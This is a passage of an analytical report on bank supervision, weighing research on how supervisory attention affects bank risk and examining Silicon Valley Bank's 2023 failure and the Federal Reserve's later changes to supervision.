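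The 1980s slump in oil and property prices also hurt Texas and its neighbours, but a regional recession probably does not explain the failures, because Kandrac and Schlusche found none of these patterns at otherwise similar institutions with a different supervisor. The timing also supports their explanation, since the patterns ended when 250 examiners arrived.

The result is harder to apply to an ordinary staff cut, because this cut was close to total and many thrifts in the 1980s had little capital left. Deposit insurance let them keep attracting money, so their owners could gamble on risky loans and leave the insurer with most of the losses. A well-capitalised bank would have less reason to gamble if it lost its examiners. Still, research on less extreme cases points the same way. Hirtle and colleagues cite two studies that found higher risk and lower profits at nearby banks after supervisory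 offices closed.

### Inspections that uncover bad loans

Inspections in Italy come closer to an experiment, because the Bank of Italy chose which smaller banks to inspect partly at random. Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues found in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (2019) that inspected banks reclassified more loans as non-performing, meaning they admitted the borrower was unlikely to repay in full. Before an inspection, some banks had apparently kept lending to weak companies to avoid recording losses, a practice called evergreening.

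Lending then fell for a time. One of the economists explained in a summary of the work that inspected banks cut credit to ailing firms and partly replaced it with loans to more productive ones. The productive firms hired more people and invested more.

Supervision therefore increased reported bad loans. Studies that use bad loans to measure risk can be misleading, since a bank that reports its losses can look riskier than one that hides them. If closer supervision also made the top American banks report more losses, Hirtle and colleagues may have underestimated how much safer those banks' loans were.

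The Italian study's main limitation is that it covers inspections of mostly small banks, in a country where weak borrowers were a common problem. It shows that examiners can correct a bank's accounts and improve its lending, but not how often they prevent a failure.

Software can also prompt banks to correct problems. Brazil's central bank uses supervisory technology to find inconsistencies in banks' credit risk reports. In *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik found that when supervisors acted on the results, banks revealed misreported risks and tightened credit to less creditworthy firms. This is encouraging for authorities that rely on automated checks to supervise small banks, but someone at the central bank still had to act on each warning. Because the software selects banks with unusual reports, comparing them with other banks also gives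 weaker evidence than a comparison based on random selection.

Demartis (2026) used confidential data on large euro area banks from 2020 to 2024 to compare two ways of supervising commercial property loans. On-site inspections study one bank in depth, while targeted reviews examine risk management at many banks from a distance. Banks set aside more money to cover possible losses after both. The increase persisted after inspections, but after targeted reviews it was immediate and soon faded.

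The choice resembles the Federal Reserve's choice between examining a single bank and running a horizontal review. A horizontal review reaches more banks for the same staff time, but supervisors may need to return for the improvement to last. The evidence is weaker than the Italian evidence in one respect, because supervisors choose which banks to inspect and a bank with unusually low provisions might have raised them anyway. Higher provisions also prepare a bank better for losses without necessarily making its loans safer.

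### Banks near a size threshold

Size thresholds offer another way to study supervision, because banks just above and just below a threshold may be nearly identical. Eisenbach and colleagues found that American banks with more than $10 billion in assets got almost 40 percent more supervisory hours than their size and ratings alone would predict. They found no further jump at $50 billion, even though supervisors had a separate framework for banks above that size.

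Size thresholds determine how often examiners must visit a bank. According to Hirtle and colleagues, Rezende and Wu compared US banks around these cutoffs and found that banks that had to be examined more often had higher profits and smaller loan losses. The method works well unless banks deliberately choose which side of the cutoff they fall on. The results apply mainly to banks near the cutoff, which are small.

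A 2018 US law exempted some large banks from certain requirements. *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) studied 91 bank holding companies from 2015 to early 2020 and found that the exempted banks took more risk, earned higher profits and spent less on compliance. But the law changed the rules themselves, so the study cannot show how much of the extra risk came from lighter supervision.

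The start of ECB supervision in 2014 gave euro area banks two possible reasons to shrink. A bank slightly above the €30 billion threshold could try to get below it and keep its national supervisor. Banks moving to ECB supervision also faced an asset review and a stress test before the handover, so they had reason to cut risky loans and strengthen their capital.

Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism in Europe*, compared banks due to move to ECB supervision with banks that would stay under national supervision. The banks bound for the ECB cut their lending relative to the others. The economists linked this to efforts to build up capital before the ECB's review.

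Preparation better explains a broad fall in lending than avoidance does. A bank with €33 billion in assets could escape the size test by shrinking 9 percent, but one with €300 billion would have to shrink by 90 percent. Avoidance could therefore have motivated only the few banks near the threshold, and some of those would still have counted as significant under another test.

Those few banks may well have done both. By selling some loans, a bank with €31 billion in assets could improve its capital ratio before the review and possibly avoid the review. It also had good reason to act early, because banks had to wait three years to return to national supervision. An unusual cluster of banks just under €30 billion would be stronger evidence of avoidance, especially if they had sold safe securities as well as risky loans. Selling safe securities reduces a bank's size but does little to help it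 pass a review.

The comparison has two other problems. The banks bound for the ECB were generally larger, and the euro area debt crisis and new international capital rules may have affected them differently. The threshold also changes both who supervises a bank and how closely, so a difference between the two groups could reflect either change. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), an ECB working paper, names less specialised staff and greater distance from the bank as possible drawbacks of central supervision.

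American banks seem to have rarely moved to districts with more relaxed supervision. Of 353 holding companies that ranked among the ten largest in their district at some point between 1991 and 2014, only five moved to another district, usually after a merger. But moving a headquarters is much harder than selling some assets, so the rarity of these moves is weak evidence of whether banks avoid size thresholds.

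### Does attention reduce risk?

Closer supervision very probably reduces ordinary risk-taking. The district comparisons and the thrift case have different weaknesses, so the same error is unlikely to explain both results. The size of the effect is much less certain.

There is far less evidence on rare, catastrophic failures. Hirtle and colleagues had too few failures to study, so they looked at extreme results instead. The top banks were less than half as likely as their matches to have a bad-loan ratio among the worst 5 percent in the sample. Eisenbach and colleagues also found that supervision did more to prevent very bad results than to improve average ones. Both findings make it more plausible that supervision prevents disasters, although a very bad year at a $20 billion bank is far less severe than the collapse of RBS.

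The thrift study does measure failures, but of institutions much smaller than the banks that can cause an international crisis.

Bad loans and volatile profits are also incomplete measures of a bank's risk of failing. Northern Rock ran out of funding before it had suffered large losses on its mortgages. In the American comparison, the top banks had promised more credit that customers had not yet used. Hirtle and colleagues point out that this could mean more liquidity risk, since customers may all draw on their credit in a crisis. So the closely watched banks were safer by most measures, but not clearly safer against a sudden shortage of cash.

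These gaps also weaken an estimate of supervision's value by Eisenbach and colleagues, who calculated that a 1 percent increase in the Federal Reserve's supervisory budget would cost $16 million and reduce expected bankruptcy costs by about $270 million. Similar increases at two other agencies would raise the cost to $47 million. But the calculation applies an effect estimated largely from small banks to $19 trillion of assets, most of which belonged to much larger banks. A benefit several times smaller could still justify the expense, but only if supervision also reduces failures at those larger banks.

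### What does it cost in lending?

Steady, long-term attention seems to do banks little harm. The top banks in the American comparison were about as profitable as the banks they were matched with. In the estimates that best allow for regional differences, their assets and loans grew by about half a percentage point less a year. This difference could easily be chance, but the study can't rule out a real harm too small for it to detect.

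Bisetti (2023) notes that supervision could, in theory, help shareholders by saving them some of the cost of monitoring managers themselves. But Eisenbach and colleagues found that closer supervision made unusually high operating expenses more likely, as one would expect if banks spend more on compliance.

The harm from new or sudden scrutiny is clearer. Lending fell after bank inspections in Italy and before the ECB's 2014 asset review. Losing some of this credit did little harm, because it had kept failing companies alive at the expense of better ones. But a healthy firm can also lose its loan if its bank is short of capital, and finding another lender is hardest in a weak economy. Supervisors can limit this harm by inspecting different banks at different times. The ECB could not easily do so in 2014 because it wanted to know the condition of all its banks before it took responsibility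 for them.

### How fast do returns diminish?

The studies cannot settle this, because their methods largely assume the answer. Both Hirtle and colleagues and Eisenbach and colleagues measure hours on a logarithmic scale. In the model of Eisenbach and colleagues, the effect of supervision is

reduction in a bank's underlying risk score = γ × log(hours),

where γ measures how effective supervision is. Every doubling of hours therefore lowers the score by the same amount, whether a bank goes from 100 hours to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. An extra hour is worth a tenth as much at 1,000 hours as at 100. This is a reasonable assumption, but the economists did not test whether returns actually fall faster or more slowly.

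The average bank in the sample received about 1,500 hours of supervision a year, but large banks received roughly 4,500 and small ones 300. The time needed to double supervision at one large bank could instead double it at about fifteen small banks.

The effect of extra supervisory hours depends on a bank's condition as well as on the hours it already gets. Doubling the hours at a bank with the best rating has almost no effect on its chance of severe stress, because that chance is already tiny. At a bank rated 3 or worse, it lowers the chance by about 8 percentage points. Supervisors already spend over three times as long on banks with the two worst ratings as on those with the best, but the model's simulations suggest that responding more fully to risk would reduce the average probability of severe stress by another 0.17 percentage points, while ignoring the ratings would raise it by 0.39.

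The thrift case suggests that the first few examiners are especially valuable, since risk-taking rose when almost all the examiners left and stopped when others arrived. There is no comparable evidence about the last few examiners added at a very large bank. Hirtle and colleagues had to exclude the largest banks, and the crisis simulations rely on the same logarithmic assumption.

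## Silicon Valley Bank: rapid growth and late supervision, 2016 to 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, in Santa Clara, California, served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invest in them. It failed on 10 March 2023 with about $212 billion in assets, two days after it announced a loss on its investments. The San Francisco Fed supervised it jointly with California's banking regulator. They started 43 examinations, inspections and ratings reviews between January 2018 and the failure, and kept to the required schedule, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Northern Rock's supervisors, by contrast, had left long gaps between reviews.

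The OIG is the Federal Reserve's inspector general, who audits it independently. Michael Barr, then the vice chair for supervision, had already overseen an internal review, published seven weeks after the failure. In the review's covering letter, the Federal Reserve (2023) listed mismanagement by the bank first, but added that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". California's regulator reached many of the same conclusions, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2023).

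### How the bank became vulnerable

The bank's customers raised large sums from investors and deposited the money until they needed it. During the venture capital boom, deposits grew from $103 billion in 2020 to $191 billion in 2021. Federal insurance generally covers only $250,000 per depositor, and by the end of 2022 about 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured. Many customers shared investors, so they were likely to hear bad news at the same time and react the same way.

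The bank put much of this money into long-dated US government bonds and mortgage-backed securities. Its securities holdings grew from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021. The issuers were almost certain to repay, but the market price of such securities falls when interest rates rise. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth about 80 percent of its face value if new bonds pay 4 percent.

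A bank that intends to keep a security until it is repaid can label it "held to maturity", and then does not have to deduct a fall in its market price from capital. By 2021 Silicon Valley Bank held $98 billion of securities under this label, and about 65 percent of them had more than five years to run.

Between March and December 2022, the Federal Reserve raised its official interest rate from 0.25 to 4.5 percent. Over that year, unrealised losses on the held-to-maturity securities, which the bank would suffer if it sold them, grew from $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion, almost as much as the bank's equity of $15.5 billion. The bank could avoid the losses by holding the securities until they were repaid, but only if its depositors left their money in the bank until then.

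New venture capital funding had slowed, so customers had already begun to spend their deposits or move them to accounts that paid interest. The bank replaced these deposits with borrowing, which rose from $121 million in early 2022 to $18.4 billion by October. Its managers, who expected interest rates to fall, also removed the hedges that protected its income against rising rates.

On 8 March 2023, the bank's parent announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after, together about 85 percent of deposits. Uninsured customers had reason to leave early because they would lose almost nothing by doing so and could lose money if they stayed.

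The run was far faster than earlier ones. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. Silicon Valley Bank was badly prepared to borrow against its securities in an emergency, and in 2022 it had not tested its access to the Federal Reserve's emergency loans. The FDIC later put the loss to its insurance fund at about $16 billion.

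### Ratings and staff time as the bank grew

The table shows how the bank's assets and supervision changed over time. The ratings are CAMELS grades, where 1 is best. The last column counts only findings that were still open when the bank failed.

| Date | Assets | Portfolio | Staff or hours | Overall rating | Liquidity rating | Findings never closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | $50 billion | Regional | About 8 people | 2 | 1 | 0 |
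| End of 2019 | Almost $70 billion | Regional | 7,919 hours in 2019 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| End of 2020 | $113 billion | Regional | 6,872 hours in 2020 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| End of 2021 | $209 billion | Large | New team still recruiting | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| End of August 2022 | $211 billion | Large | 24,719 hours in 2022 | 3 | 2 | 21 |
| March 2023 | $212 billion | Large | 15 full-time staff in December 2022 | 3 | 2 | 31 |

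Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar firms. Yet supervisors did not lower any of its ratings from at least 2017 until August 2022.

In the regional portfolio, supervisors used a model called Bank Exams Tailored to Risk to help plan their time. The model's recommendation for the bank was 4,870 hours in 2019 and 3,920 in 2020. Staff spent far more than that in both years, but their hours still fell by 13 percent in 2020 while the bank's assets grew by more than 60 percent. Hours would have risen by about 40 percent if they had increased with the bank's size at the rate the New York Fed economists estimated for banks in general.

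The pandemic was one reason for the fall. The Federal Reserve paused on-site work at regional banks in 2020 and gave priority to those that lent to hotels, restaurants and other hard-hit businesses. It judged Silicon Valley Bank to be low risk, and supervisors cancelled five planned examinations of the bank.

### Why the move to the large-bank portfolio took so long

The bank nearly came under closer supervision much earlier. At the end of 2017 it had about $50 billion in assets, which was then the threshold, and examiners had begun to discuss the transition with its managers. In 2018 Congress relaxed the rules for banks of this size, and the Federal Reserve raised its own supervisory threshold to $100 billion. The Federal Reserve estimates that these changes delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years.

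The new threshold applied to average assets over four quarters, which kept a bank from changing portfolios because of one unusual quarter. But an average responds slowly to rapid growth. Suppose a bank ends four successive quarters with $70 billion, $80 billion, $95 billion and $115 billion. Its average is $90 billion, so it stays in the regional portfolio. If it reaches $145 billion in the next quarter, the average rises to about $109 billion and the bank moves.

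Silicon Valley Bank's assets passed $100 billion in December 2020, but its average assets did not pass that level until the second quarter of 2021, when the bank had about $161 billion. The inspector general therefore dates the transfer to June 2021. The Federal Reserve's review dates it to February, but the regional team continued to rate the bank until July.

The new team also formed slowly. In March 2021 the San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more people, which would bring the total to 20. The Board of Governors approved six posts in May, and in June it approved the other six for the following year's budget. The San Francisco Fed chose a team leader in June and two senior managers in August, but did not fully staff the team until August 2022.

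The stricter rules for large banks also had transition periods. The bank did not have to meet the new liquidity stress-testing requirements until July 2022, and the Federal Reserve would not have stress-tested it until 2024.

### What supervisors knew and what they did

Supervisors recorded most of the bank's weaknesses well before the run:

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
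| March 2019 | Deposits came mainly from venture capital and private equity firms and could leave at short notice | Issued a finding on liquidity management, but kept the liquidity rating at 1 |
| 2020 and 2021 | The bank was breaking its own limits on long-term interest rate risk | Gave advice, but issued no finding |
| February 2021 | Its technology controls were less than satisfactory | Issued urgent findings and warned of an enforcement action, then dropped the action |
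| November 2021 | Its liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plan had basic flaws | Issued six findings, but postponed new ratings |
| May 2022 | Its board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective | Issued three urgent findings, then lowered the overall rating in August |
| June 2022 | Its unrealised losses were among the highest at any bank | Put its parent company on a watch list |
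| August 2022 | By its own stress test, it was about $18 billion short of what it would need in a 30-day crisis | Relied on its plan to find more funding |
| November 2022 | Its model wrongly predicted that higher rates would increase its income | Issued one finding and planned to lower another rating in early 2023 |
| February 2023 | Unrealised losses had reached 110 percent of capital the previous September | Briefed the Board of Governors |

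The warning of June 2022 came from surveillance staff at the Board of Governors, who compare data on many banks. Two months later, however, the team supervising the bank wrote that its large holdings of cash and securities reduced the risks of its rapid growth. That team was considering mainly how likely the issuers were to repay, while the surveillance staff were looking at what the securities would fetch if the bank had to sell them.

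### Did the bank have too few supervisors?

If a shortage of staff was the main cause, we would expect supervisors to have missed problems while the team was small and dealt with them once it grew. The years before mid-2021 fit this pattern well. About three examiners worked mainly on the bank, and others joined them for particular examinations. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reports that one examiner might have two or three weeks to cover interest rate risk, the investment portfolio, liquidity and the bank's models.

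The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners also lacked experience, because they came from a pool that mostly worked on smaller banks. When specialists from across the Federal Reserve joined a liquidity examination in August 2021, they immediately found serious flaws.

The explanation works less well for 2022, when supervisors spent more than three times as many hours on the bank as in 2019. They still rated its liquidity satisfactory and did not examine its interest rate risk in depth. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because a new team has to learn about a bank before judging it. But the six liquidity findings were ready by November 2021, and lowering a rating based on them would have taken little extra staff time.

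### Did closer supervision start too late?

If the regional portfolio was the problem, supervision should have improved sharply after the transfer, and in one respect it did. The regional team gave the bank's liquidity the best possible rating in May 2021, and six months later the large-bank team issued its six liquidity findings.

However, the regional team could find those flaws without the large-bank rules. The Federal Reserve concluded that the bank's practices fell short of guidance for banks of every size, as well as the stricter standards for large ones. Senior officials had worried that supervisors might seem to impose the stricter standards early. That concern was a reason not to demand full compliance with those standards, but supervisors could still check the bank thoroughly against the ordinary guidance.

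The transfer also delayed the bank's new ratings. The new team considered lowering them in late 2021, but the previous team had just judged the bank satisfactory. Officials decided that they needed more evidence to reverse that judgement, and put off the new ratings until August 2022. A team that had followed the bank throughout might have changed its view more easily, or it might have been even more reluctant to do so.

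A late transfer cannot explain what happened afterwards. The bank spent about 20 months under the large-bank team before it failed.

### Did supervisors study the wrong risks?

The choice of subjects suggests that they often did. Of the 43 examinations and reviews, seven dealt with information technology and six with money laundering and sanctions. Only two were devoted to liquidity, one of which was unfinished when the bank failed, and none were devoted to interest rate risk. Of the 31 open findings, about 14 concerned technology or data security, six liquidity and one interest rate risk.

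These counts are crude, because one finding can matter more than ten others and supervisors had to do some of this work whatever they thought of the bank. But the planning model had the same bias. For 2019 it recommended 3,920 hours on credit, about 80 percent of the total, and 50 hours on liquidity. The Federal Reserve had developed the model for small banks, and this split might suit one that mostly makes loans. Silicon Valley Bank kept more of its assets in securities, and its depositors could withdraw their money within a day. Supervisors could depart from the model, but some felt unable to, and one called its recommended hours "a detrimental handcuff".

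The regional team noticed weak risk management but excused it because the bank was profitable and growing. The large-bank team focused on risk management but paid too little attention to the bank's deteriorating finances. It considered examining interest rate risk in 2022 but postponed the examination to 2023 to deal with governance and liquidity first.

Supervisors made that choice partly because they had rated the bank's sensitivity to market risk as satisfactory for years, which made the subject seem less urgent. Northern Rock had likewise seemed less urgent to the FSA, which thought it unlikely to fail. But SVB's supervisors found the right problem with its liquidity. In November 2021, 16 months before the run, they told the bank that its stress tests made poor assumptions about deposits and that its plan for finding emergency funds was unrealistic.

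### Why did the findings not lead to stronger action?

All six liquidity findings were still open when the bank failed, which is consistent with supervisors identifying problems but not making the bank fix them. The bank had introduced a better stress test, which showed that it was short of liquid assets. In October 2022 its managers changed some of the test's assumptions, which cut the 30-day liquidity requirement by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Supervisors knew of the change and planned to assess it in 2023.

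By then, the shortfall apparently broke a rule that had applied to the bank since July. The Federal Reserve's reviewers thought an urgent finding would have been appropriate. Supervisors could also have sought an enforcement action to limit the bank's risks while it repaired its controls. They began drafting an informal one, a memorandum of understanding, but had not finished it when the bank failed more than seven months later.

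The official accounts differ on why supervisors were cautious. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. No written policy required either. The reviewers could not measure the effect of this pressure, but concluded that it had probably contributed to the delays.

The law firm Davis Polk notes that the Federal Reserve's inspector general did not blame a less assertive culture and was more critical of the supervisory staff than the Federal Reserve was. The two accounts differ on why supervisors dropped an enforcement action in 2021. According to the Federal Reserve, staff gave it up because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. According to the inspector general, staff learned that the action would need a legal review, consulted California's regulator and decided to monitor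 the bank's progress instead.

The evidence of pressure comes mostly from interviews after the failure, when staff had some reason to blame people above them. But officials at the Board of Governors did agree to the decision to postpone the ratings in late 2021. Board staff, who also assess the regional Reserve Banks, rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" in 2022 and singled out the Silicon Valley Bank team for its "superior ability". So if the team's caution was a mistake, the Board staff who reviewed its work made the same mistake.

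The bank's chief executive sat on the San Francisco Fed's board, which raised suspicions of favouritism. Directors cannot take part in supervision or see confidential supervisory information, and the inspector general's staff heard of no case in which he influenced supervision.

Supervisors' slowness to act did the most damage in early 2022. At the end of 2021 the bank's unrealised losses were only about $1.6 billion. It could still have sold many of its long-dated securities at a bearable cost, and supervisors already had their findings on its liquidity. A year later, the unrealised losses had grown to nearly $18 billion, and an order to sell securities then might well have set off the run it was meant to prevent.

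Weak follow-up therefore best explains the supervisory failures on liquidity after November 2021. It explains less about interest rate risk, because supervisors issued no finding on it until November 2022. Their main failure there was paying too little attention to the risk. The small regional team and the late transfer matter mostly because they delayed a serious examination until the bank had bought most of its securities.

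### What could an earlier transfer have changed?

If the bank had moved to the large-bank team in December 2020, when it first passed $100 billion, and each later supervisory step had also come six months sooner, the team would have issued its liquidity findings in May 2021. It would have lowered the ratings in February 2022, just before official interest rates began to rise, giving the bank a chance to respond while its losses were still fairly small. This assumes that the Federal Reserve had also recruited the team earlier, which was possible because the bank was forecasting further growth and planning an acquisition.

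One Reserve Bank official suggested bringing in large-bank specialists when a growing bank reaches $75 billion. Silicon Valley Bank would have reached that point in 2020, before most of the new deposits arrived. A joint examination at that point could have tested how the bank would cope if its customers withdrew their money at the same time. The examination would have needed an exception to the pandemic pause, but the bank's growth would have been a good reason for one.

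Keeping the old $50 billion threshold would have done more, because it would have brought in a new team and stricter rules several years before the run. The Federal Reserve estimates that, under the requirements in force before 2019, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, which would have given supervisors a clear breach to act on. But the strictest of those requirements applied only above certain limits on size or foreign exposure, and the bank might have managed its balance sheet to stay below them.

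None of these changes would have guaranteed a thorough examination of interest rate risk. The large-bank team postponed that examination even after surveillance staff had identified the bank as one of the most exposed. If the team had started earlier, it might have finished its work on governance and liquidity in time to begin the interest rate examination in 2022.

### Signature Bank's vacant posts

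Signature Bank, a New York bank with about $110 billion in assets, failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. It too had grown quickly and relied heavily on uninsured deposits, and many of its customers withdrew their money after hearing about the run in California. Its main federal supervisor was the FDIC, so its failure allows a comparison with Silicon Valley Bank, which had a different supervisor.

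The evidence of a staff shortage is stronger for Signature Bank than for Silicon Valley Bank. The FDIC's *Supervision of Signature Bank*, published in April 2023, reports that since 2020 an average of about 40 percent of the posts for supervising large banks in the agency's New York office had been vacant or held by temporary staff. Because of the shortage, examiners finished some reviews of Signature late and never completed others. The San Francisco Fed, by contrast, had filled its new team for Silicon Valley Bank seven months before that bank failed.

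Even so, vacancies do not fully explain why the FDIC acted late on Signature. The FDIC concluded that it should have lowered the bank's management rating as early as the second half of 2021. A short-staffed office may take longer to gather evidence for a downgrade, but examiners had already criticised Signature's liquidity management for years and knew the bank was slow to respond. An authority that reviews its own failure also has some reason to stress a lack of staff, because that supports a request for a larger budget.

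The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in a preliminary review in April 2023 that supervisors had identified weaknesses at both banks but had not escalated their response in time. In March 2024, it criticised the Federal Reserve's procedures because they often lacked clear, measurable criteria for escalation. Examiners therefore had to decide case by case how long a bank could leave a finding unresolved before they took stronger action.

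## How the Federal Reserve changed its supervision after Silicon Valley Bank

Two officials have led the Federal Reserve's supervision for most of the time since Silicon Valley Bank failed. Both accept that supervisors acted too slowly, but they drew different lessons from the failure. Michael Barr, vice chair for supervision until February 2025, thought examiners should have stepped in earlier and pressed harder. Michelle Bowman, who took over in June 2025, thinks they spent too much effort on process and too little on the risks that can make a bank fail.

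### Barr's reading, and the changes up to early 2025

Barr's 2023 review called for earlier scrutiny of fast-growing banks, smoother transitions when banks move between portfolios, and quicker escalation when a bank doesn't fix a problem. The Washington Examiner's *'Unflinching' Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley Bank's downfall* reported that he wanted more "speed, force, and agility". According to KQED, the review also blamed the looser rules of 2019 and less assertive supervision.

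The clearest change was in how the Federal Reserve supervised banks with unusual businesses. In August 2023 it created a programme of specialists to supervise banks' cryptoasset business and their more complex partnerships with technology companies. The specialists worked alongside a bank's ordinary examiners, so a small bank with an unusual business could get expert attention without moving to a higher portfolio. In August 2025 the Federal Reserve decided to end the programme and return the work to normal supervision, according to its *Regulatory Developments* page.

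Supervisors also seem to have pressed more banks to correct problems. The Federal Reserve reports that outstanding findings at community and regional banks fell in 2025 to roughly their level before the 2023 failures, so they must have risen in between. Quicker escalation could explain the rise, but so could higher interest rates, which had exposed real weaknesses at many banks.

As Barr was leaving the post in February 2025, he said that the Federal Reserve had made "important changes" since the failure but still had to get the staff in place, in remarks quoted by the ABA Banking Journal (2025). There is little public evidence that transfers between portfolios became smoother.

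### Bowman's reading, and the Starling review

Bowman was already a governor when the bank failed, and she soon asked for an outside review. She argued that the internal reviews had not reached consistent conclusions and that the Federal Reserve should establish the facts before it changed the rules, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023). In January 2026 she hired a consulting firm, Starling, to examine the failure again.

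She announced its first findings in September 2026. Staff knew or should have known about the bank's main vulnerabilities by March 2022 but did not act promptly and decisively, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Starling attributed the delay partly to a "culture of risk aversion", in which staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and partly to confusion about who could decide. It found that neither the regulatory changes that began in 2018 nor any order from Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision until October 2021, caused the delay.

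Starling's finding contradicts Barr's review less than it appears to, because it concerns why staff did not act on what they knew from March 2022, while the review also covered why close supervision had begun so late. The higher size threshold could explain the late start, and fear of being wrong could explain the slow response in 2022. The source of that fear is harder to establish. Quarles's departure in October 2021 does not settle the question, because staff told Barr's reviewers that they had felt pressure from 2018 to gather more evidence before acting, and habits formed under one official can easily outlast him.

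The evidence is also less new than the announcement might suggest. The preliminary findings assess the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026).

Senators objected to the choice of firm. A June letter called Starling "deeply connected" to Quarles, and a July letter asked the Federal Reserve's inspector general whether yet another review was a waste of money (both published by the Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the findings appeared to "rewrite history". Bowman replied that the purpose was to learn from the failure. The possible conflict of interest matters most for the finding that clears Quarles and much less for the finding that staff were slow, because the earlier reviews also reached it.

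### The operating principles of 2025 and 2026

Bowman changed how examiners work without waiting for Starling. In October 2025 two of her senior officials sent staff a memo, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025), telling them to concentrate on "material financial risks" and not to give excessive attention to procedures and documents that posed no material risk to the bank. For lesser shortcomings, examiners could make a nonbinding "supervisory observation".

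An update dated April 2026, Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, filled in the details and softened some of the first memo's instructions:

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Examining a subsidiary bank that another agency supervises | Only if relying on that agency is "impossible" | Only if relying on it is "not reasonably possible", for example because it withholds information |
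| Checking that a bank has fixed a problem | Rely on the bank's internal auditors if they have a satisfactory rating | Assess the auditors' work first, then rely on it if it is satisfactory |
| Fixes that may not last | Close the finding, then monitor the bank | Close the finding, then issue a new one or take stronger action if the fix fails |
| Standard for a finding | To follow | A significant probability of significant harm to the bank's finances, or significant harm already done |
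| Standard for an enforcement action over unsafe practices | To follow | An "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, or such harm already done |

"Abnormal" means substantially higher than normal, or significant. Examiners need enough evidence to make their estimates of probability and harm plausible, and the vice chair can grant exceptions. The standard for findings applies only to threats to a bank's safety and soundness, so examiners can still issue a finding for a violation of law. If a bank finds a serious deficiency itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners will normally record only an observation.

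One argument for relying on other regulators is that a 1999 law already requires the Federal Reserve to use their examinations as far as possible when it assesses a holding company. Relying on them also keeps two agencies from asking the same bank the same questions. Barr (2025), in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, objected that the other agencies were cutting staff deeply too. The instruction would have made little difference at Silicon Valley Bank, because it excludes banks for which the Federal Reserve is the main federal supervisor.

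Barr also objected to letting a bank's own auditors confirm that the bank had fixed a problem. A similar arrangement at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies, drew criticism from their regulator's inspector general in 2018. The April update partly meets this objection by requiring examiners to assess the auditors' work. But the LISCC manual had required examiners to do their own tests before lifting the terms of an enforcement action, and the new principles normally rule out such tests if the auditors are effective.

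### Would the new standard have helped at Silicon Valley Bank?

Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank gave technology far more attention than interest rate risk, which supports Bowman's complaint about priorities. An instruction to put material financial risk first might well have moved some of that time to interest rate risk.

The higher standard for findings is harder to defend. Guynn and Williams give two examples of harm that would clearly be significant: a loss that leaves a bank less than well capitalised, even if only when its assets are valued at market prices, and a large, rapid outflow of cash. By September 2022 Silicon Valley Bank's unrealised losses were large enough that a finding on interest rate risk would easily have met the standard, but it was already too late to sell the securities safely.

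Supervisory action would have been most useful in November 2021, when examiners issued their liquidity findings. Under the new standard, they would have had to show a significant probability of a damaging outflow at a bank that was attracting money. They could have pointed to its uninsured depositors, but a cautious team might easily have issued only an observation, which the bank could have addressed as it chose.

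If Starling is right that examiners were afraid to act without certainty, asking them to estimate probability and harm before each finding could also make them more hesitant. Bowman's supporters could answer that a written test gives examiners a basis for their findings and requires a plausible estimate rather than proof. That may be true for a confident team with senior backing. But the April memo also encourages banks to report breaches of the principles to senior officials, and *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Mint, cited several people who said that supervisors had sidelined some examiners after banks complained to Bowman. Daniel Tarullo, a former governor, warned that examiners learn from such cases that pushing banks harder leads to reprimands and being passed over for promotion.

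Bowman denied that she was weakening supervision, saying that the principles were "sharpening" its focus (Federal Reserve, 2025). In February 2026 she added that examiners would still issue findings on risk management "where appropriate", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Vice Chair Details Plan to Tailor Bank Regulation and Supervision*.

### The review of old findings

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve also began reviewing every outstanding safety-and-soundness finding against the new standard. Supervisors close a finding if the bank has fixed the problem. They also close a finding, or downgrade it to an observation, if the problem poses no significant probability of significant harm.

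Supervisors completed the first phase in March and told banks the results by the end of the month. In the second phase, they worked through the remaining findings with banks and other agencies, aiming to finish by midyear. The Federal Reserve's June report gives no count of the findings that supervisors closed or downgraded.

Observations still have some force. Randall Guynn, the director of the supervision division, told a conference in November 2026 that banks should take them seriously but could "do it your way", according to Moore & Van Allen's *Five Takeaways From The Clearing House Annual Conference* (2026). If a bank ignores an observation, examiners may later turn it into a finding. Until then, the bank does not have to go through the formal process of plans, deadlines and checks. Silicon Valley Bank was slow to correct its problems even under that process.

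### Smaller horizontal reviews

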